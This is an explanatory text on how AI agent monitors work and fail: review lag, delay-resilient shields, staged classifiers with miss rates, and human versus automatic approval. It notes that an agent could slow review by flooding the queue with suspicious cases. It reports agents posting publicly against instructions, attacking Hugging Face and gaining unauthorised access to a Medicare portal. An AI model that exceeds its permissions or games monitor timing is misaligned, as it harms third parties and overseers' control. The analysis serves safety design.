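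*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* provides stronger evidence against the assumption. When three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B discussed hard maths problems, they rarely changed their answers after the first round, but 89% of the changes produced a wrong answer. In 13.6% of the problems that all three had solved at the start, at least one agent was wrong by the end. Replacing one copy with an honest agent based on gpt-oss-120b reduced the share of changes that produced a wrong answer to 35%.

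A panel could avoid unstable votes by separating discussion from voting. Each member would discuss the case for a fixed number of rounds and then sign a final vote. An ordinary program would run the consensus protocol on the signed votes, so a model that later gave a different answer couldn't change the result. This arrangement is inferred from the experiments, none of which tested it.

The number of discussion rounds would still matter. Without discussion, the panel in Lee and colleagues' test would have avoided the malicious agents' influence, but Llama 3.1-8B would have lost the chance to improve from 43% to 79% on the exam questions. A panel could record votes before and after the discussion and refer the case to a person if the majority changed.

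## Monitors that lag behind the agent

A judge who waits for a late objection can still reach the right verdict about a claim. A monitor that waits may find that the agent has already deleted the files. Whether a panel or a single program does the reviewing, it matters how far the agent can get before the verdict arrives. There are three main arrangements:

- Under blocking review, the agent carries out an action only after the monitor approves it.
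- Under after-the-fact review, the monitor reads the record of actions that the agent has already carried out, perhaps days later.
- Under review with a bounded lag, the agent can act without approval, but it has to stop and wait whenever it gets a fixed time or a fixed number of actions ahead of the monitor.

### What a late verdict can still do

Let L be the lag between an action and the moment the monitor's response takes effect. It includes the time for the record to reach the monitor, for the monitor to decide, and for a stop command to work. Let h be the time between the action and the point when the harm becomes irreversible.

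If L is shorter than h, the monitor can prevent lasting harm. If L is longer, it would have to respond before seeing the action. It would then have the same evidence whether the agent was deleting a temporary file or the only copy of a database, so it could not stop one without stopping the other. Preventing lasting harm reliably therefore requires either blocking review or a lag shorter than h. Earlier suspicious behaviour may justify stopping the agent sooner, but this helps only if the warning comes early enough for the response to take effect before the harm is permanent.

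The value of h depends on the action. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, a monitor has nearly 30 days to notice a deleted file. An email may be irreversible within seconds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an intermediate case. During an internal evaluation, a model found a faster way to train a small language model and posted it on a public site, although it had been told to post results only to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the same public benchmark had already read it, and six successive record entries cited it. The model had been trying for about an hour before it managed to post, so a monitor running a few minutes behind would probably have had time to stop it.

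Designers can sometimes make h longer. If a mail server holds every outgoing message for ten minutes, a monitor with a shorter lag can stop a harmful email before it is sent. This is equivalent to blocking review that approves a message by default if the monitor hasn't responded within ten minutes, so every message still goes out if the monitor hangs.

A verdict that comes too late to prevent an action can still reveal what happened, help people repair some of the damage and discourage repetition. After-the-fact review is much better at catching repeated violations than one-off ones. If reviewers check a random 1% of actions, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 violations, but only a 1% chance of catching a violation that happens once. Deterrence also requires that the agent or operator expect to be caught and have something to lose.

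### How far ahead the agent gets

The number of unreviewed actions equals the rate of actions times the lag. An agent that acts every 5 seconds takes 12 actions a minute, so a 10-minute lag leaves 120 actions unreviewed at any moment. In the trace by Zhu and colleagues, 10% of the waits for a person's next message lasted more than 20.6 minutes, long enough for about 250 actions at that rate.

A cap on unreviewed actions limits this exposure but slows the agent down. The table shows how long the same agent would take to complete 1,000 actions.

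| Arrangement | Most unreviewed actions | Time for 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-minute lag, no cap | 120 | 1.4 hours |
| 10-minute lag, cap of 20 | 20 | 8.3 hours |
| Blocking review that takes 10 minutes | 0 | 7 days |
| Blocking review that takes 1 second | 0 | 1.7 hours |

These figures assume enough reviewers to work on many actions at once. They suggest why blocking review of every step is practical when the reviewer is a fast program but not when it is a person. The cap also limits only the number of harmful actions, so if a single action can do all the damage, a cap of 20 is little better than 120.

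### Acting on old information

Control theorists can calculate precisely how early a monitor with delayed information must intervene. Suppose the monitor sees only the agent's distance, in steps, from the nearest unsafe state, and each step reduces that distance by at most one. The monitor's reading, d, is k steps old.

If the monitor's reading of distance d is k steps old, the agent may have used all k steps to get closer, so its true distance may be only d − k. One more step could reduce that to d − k − 1, which is above zero only if d is at least k + 2. The monitor must therefore intervene when the observed distance is k + 1 or less.

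This rule also suffices if the agent starts further away and an intervention stops it at once. The readings fall by at most one per step, so the monitor reads exactly k + 1 before it reads anything lower. The agent is then still at least one step from the unsafe state.

With up-to-date information (k = 0), the monitor can wait to intervene until the agent is one step from danger. With readings three steps old, it has to intervene at an observed distance of four, and most of these interventions may be unnecessary. If the agent were equally likely to move closer or further away at each step, it would actually be one step from danger in only one out of eight such cases.

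With a lag of 120 actions, the monitor would have to intervene whenever the agent was within 121 actions of doing harm. An agent with command-line access is almost always one command away from serious harm, so a monitor with any lag would have to stop nearly every action. This is another reason such agents need blocking review for dangerous commands.

### How to compute a delay-resilient shield

A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. The underlying model is a safety game between a controller, which tries to avoid unsafe states forever, and an environment, which may do its worst. Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, describe how to solve the game when the controller has up-to-date information:

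1. Mark every unsafe state as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if the environment can move from it to a lost state, or if every action available to the controller leads to one.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.

The shield then allows only actions that lead to unmarked states. In the distance example with no delay, every state at a distance of one or more is winnable if the controller can stand still.

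*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields for the case where information about the world arrives up to δ steps late. The shield still checks each action before the agent carries it out, so this is blocking review with old information. It computes every state the world could now be in, given an earlier state, the actions it has allowed since, and the moves the environment could have made unseen. It allows an action only if the action is safe in all of those states and leaves a safe way to continue.

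The shield has to keep a record of the actions it has let through. Chen and colleagues give a game in which the right move from one position depends on an earlier order that hasn't taken effect yet, so a controller with no record of its pending orders would eventually lose. They also show that only the total delay matters, whether it comes before or after the decision. In the distance example, if a stop command takes m steps to work, the monitor must intervene at an observed distance of k + m + 1.

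The obvious way to handle delay is to treat each combination of a state and a list of pending actions as a new state, then solve the larger game as before. But the number of states grows exponentially with the delay. With three possible actions, a delay of three steps multiplies it by 27, and a delay of ten steps by 59,049.

Chen and colleagues instead solve the game with no delay, discard the lost states, solve what remains with a delay of one, and continue until they reach the delay they need. Discarding states is safe because a state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with every longer one. If a controller could win with the longer delay, it could also win with the shorter one by waiting before it acts. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends the algorithm to controllers that remember fewer pending actions, which is enough to win some games.

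When several replacement actions are safe, the shield of Cano Córdoba and colleagues selects the one that maximises either the expected distance from the nearest unsafe state or the longest delay under which the agent would still be safe. The distance takes much less computation, and the two rules gave the same replacement in most states.

### What delay does to the difficulty

*On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a controller can win a safety game under every fixed delay is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems the original debate game can settle. Deciding whether the controller can win under one given delay is at least that hard, but its exact difficulty remains open.

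The longest delay a controller can tolerate may be exponential in the size of the game. Fränzle and colleagues describe games whose size grows in proportion to n, and which a controller can win with a delay of 2ⁿ steps but not with a delay of 2ⁿ + 2. With n = 20, the controller can guarantee a win with a delay of just over a million steps, but not if the delay is two steps longer. They also prove that for every safety game there is a delay, at most exponential in the game's size, for which the following holds: if a controller can win with that delay, it can win with any delay.

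Delay can also leave neither side with a sure way to win. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the environment calls heads or tails and the controller has to repeat the call. This is trivial without delay, but with any delay the controller has to guess, so it can't be sure of winning. The environment can't be sure of winning either, because the controller might guess right every time. A monitor that faces the same problem can ensure safety only with some probability.

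These games proceed in steps, whereas *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) studies games with continuous clocks, where the controller schedules actions that take effect later. In the paper's example, a box moves along a conveyor belt through stations called Hole, Paint and Piston, spending 8 to 10 seconds at each. The controller must push the box off while it is at Piston, but its order takes 13 or 22 seconds to work. The box reaches Piston 16 to 20 seconds after it arrives at Hole and leaves after 24 to 30 seconds. It is certain to be at Piston between 20 and 24 seconds, so a 22-second order sent when it arrives at Hole will work. If the box could spend as little as 6 seconds at each station, it might leave Piston as early as 18 seconds or arrive as late as 20, so no strategy would be guaranteed to succeed.

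Larsen and Zimmermann show that no algorithm can solve all such games if the number of pending actions is unlimited. If the number is limited, their algorithm takes doubly exponential time.

A designer still needs a bound on the delay to know which shield to build. A strategy built for one delay also works for shorter delays, but it may fail for longer ones.

### Tests in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driver program they had made more reckless than usual. In one scenario, the driver's car and another car approached a crossing without traffic lights. The shield received information about the other car up to three half-second steps late. The shield tracked both cars' positions and speeds, which gave about 1.1 million combinations.

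The cars never collided in tests with different starting positions and speeds. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier and intervened over a longer period. It also switched on and off several times in a single run, because it kept guarding against dangerous moves that the other car didn't make.

In another scenario, the car approached a crosswalk. The model allowed a pedestrian to move one metre per step, so with a delay of three steps the pedestrian might be three metres from the last observed position. The car never broke the safety rule against exceeding 2 metres per second within 5 metres of a pedestrian ahead. The shield occasionally calculated that no action was safe, which the paper attributes to rounding positions and speeds to whole steps. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

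A simpler test measured how much performance the agent lost. A robot collected treasures on a grid while avoiding a child who chased it. The table gives averages over 100 plays of 2,000 steps each, with the shield that maximises distance from danger.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

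A delay of three steps reduced the robot's score by more than a third. These experiments support the theory for cases where the designers have a model of the world, a list of unsafe states and a limit on delay. Nobody has a comparable model of everything an AI agent might do with a computer. A monitor with older information probably still needs to intervene earlier and more often, but the formal guarantee doesn't apply to these agents.

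### Stages and queues

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a staged monitor for a coding agent. The monitor does not use such a model, and it sorts actions partly by how easily a person could reverse them. The agent can read files freely. It can also edit files within its project without waiting, because a developer can later review and undo those edits. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, need approval from an automatic check.

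A fast filter checks each of these actions and is deliberately tuned to flag them readily. If it flags an action, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The table shows each arrangement's error rate.

| | Filter alone | Filter and second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
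| Synthetic data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look prevents many needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true rate of missed actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

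The second look greatly reduces how much people have to review. Suppose an agent submits a harmless action to the check every 5 seconds, or 720 an hour, and a person reviews every action the check flags. The filter alone would send that person about 61 cases an hour, so at a minute per case they could not keep up with even one agent. After the second look, only about 3 cases an hour remain, and the same person could just about cover 20 agents.

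Running a reviewer so close to capacity causes long waits, however. In a simple queue, cases arrive independently at an average rate of λ an hour, one reviewer handles them in order at an average rate of μ an hour, and review times are exponentially distributed. The mean time from arrival to verdict is

1/(μ − λ) hours.

| Cases arriving per hour (μ = 60) | Mean time to a verdict | Share taking over 30 minutes |
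|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 minutes | 0.7% |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 58 | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 59 | 60 minutes | 61% |
| 60 or more | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

A 16% increase in arrivals, from 50 to 58 an hour, makes the wait five times as long. An agent that would gain from a late review could cause this delay by producing eight more suspicious cases an hour, so it makes sense to limit how many cases one agent can send. A second reviewer would cut the 30-minute wait to about 1.3 minutes, though each reviewer would be idle about half the time.

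The average lag of a staged pipeline can be misleading. Suppose the filter takes 1 second, the second look takes 10 seconds for 8.5% of actions, and a person takes 10 minutes for 0.4%. The average lag is little more than 4 seconds, but the most suspicious actions wait over 10 minutes. If the agent can continue in the meantime, it gets about 120 actions ahead while one of these is under review.

### When a stage does not answer

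When a stage times out, the pipeline can by default allow the action, block it, or hand it to another stage. Allowing the action keeps the agent working, but the monitor offers no protection during an outage, and the cases that time out may also be the hardest ones. Blocking avoids both problems, but anyone who can slow the monitor can stop the agent's work.

The best default depends on which stage fails, because each flag raises the probability that an action is dangerous. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and Anthropic's error rates for real actions applied, about 1.1% of the actions that the filter flags would be dangerous, compared with about 17% of those that the second look also flags.

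Suppose a dangerous action does harm H, holding up a harmless one does harm C, and the chance of danger is p. Blocking is then better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C. If the second look times out, H must be more than about 91 times C to justify blocking. If a person fails to answer after both automatic stages have objected, 5 times C is enough. These figures assume an invented base rate of one dangerous action in 1,000, but the difference between the stages would be large at other low rates too.

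Anthropic's system mostly avoids waiting for a person. When the automatic check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks a person, or ends the session if there is no one to ask. The description does not cover what happens if the automatic check hangs.

Ending a session can cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, just as a car that stops in the middle of a crossing may cause a collision. A shield handles this by choosing an action that is safe in every state the world might be in. Before approving the first step of a long operation, an overseer could similarly ask the agent for a safe way to abandon it. This extends the shielding idea, and none of these sources tested it on AI agents.

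### People and automatic checks

Requiring a person to approve each dangerous-looking action adds a wait, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that casts doubt on whether human approval is the safest option. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent that asked for permission before acting. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not that it measured their approvals.

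| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Tester | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automatic check | 937 (89%) |
| Either one | 943 (89.6%) |

The last row follows from the individual results, in which people stopped only six commands that the automatic check would have allowed. Adding these reviewers to the check would therefore have improved it very little. People also stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's performance stayed the same.

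Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a bad approval couldn't damage anything of theirs. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious, so they may have been easier for the check to catch than the real unauthorised actions in the earlier evaluation, 17% of which it missed.

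Some evidence from ordinary use supports this. Users of the coding agent approved 97% of individual permission requests. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the sessions.

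Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. The results therefore don't show that people are poor reviewers in general, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It may be sensible to have a program check every action promptly and a person review plans and a few serious cases.

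### Following a whole session

Checking actions one at a time can also miss cases where each step looks acceptable but the steps together produce something no user would approve. OpenAI encountered this with a model designed to work alone for long periods. After the model took several unwanted actions during internal use, OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the entire session.

If the monitor detects signs that the model is working around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines the work and can resume the session if the alarm was false. Such a monitor could use the asynchronous log-reading methods described earlier.

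Such a monitor lags even if it reads every action immediately, because it needs several steps to recognise a pattern. Suppose a plan does damage at its tenth step and the monitor can recognise it only after the seventh. The agent is then three steps from harm, so by the earlier distance rule the monitor's response can lag by at most two steps. A session monitor therefore works best with blocking review of actions that could do harm on their own.

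OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It says that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that all the misses were of low severity, but it doesn't give a detection rate or say how quickly the monitor responded. Replayed sessions also may not repeat the original behaviour. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks, but this is again a developer's assessment of its own system.

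### Discoveries days and weeks later

Two incidents in 2026 show how long detection can take when no monitor stops an action in time. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

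In the other, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the incident to 18 June and reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence of access to patient records. The Australian government described the impact as relatively minor.

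| Event | Date | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accesses the portal | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI discovers the access | Mid-August | About 58 |
| OpenAI emails the Australian agency | 10 September | 84 |
| The agency reports it to Australia's cyber security centre | 15 September | 89 |
| The prime minister announces it | 24 September | 98 |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the September dates for the email and the report to the security centre. The date of discovery comes from OpenAI's own account, which the AI incident blog Bot Mutiny relays in *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

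More than a third of the delay before the public announcement came after OpenAI had discovered the access. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. For the affected organisation, the lag includes all these steps, so a faster monitor would have shortened only part of it.

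OpenAI found the June access to the portal while reviewing older activity after the Hugging Face attack in July. The review had no fixed deadline relative to the actions it covered, and without the attack, the access might have gone unnoticed for longer.
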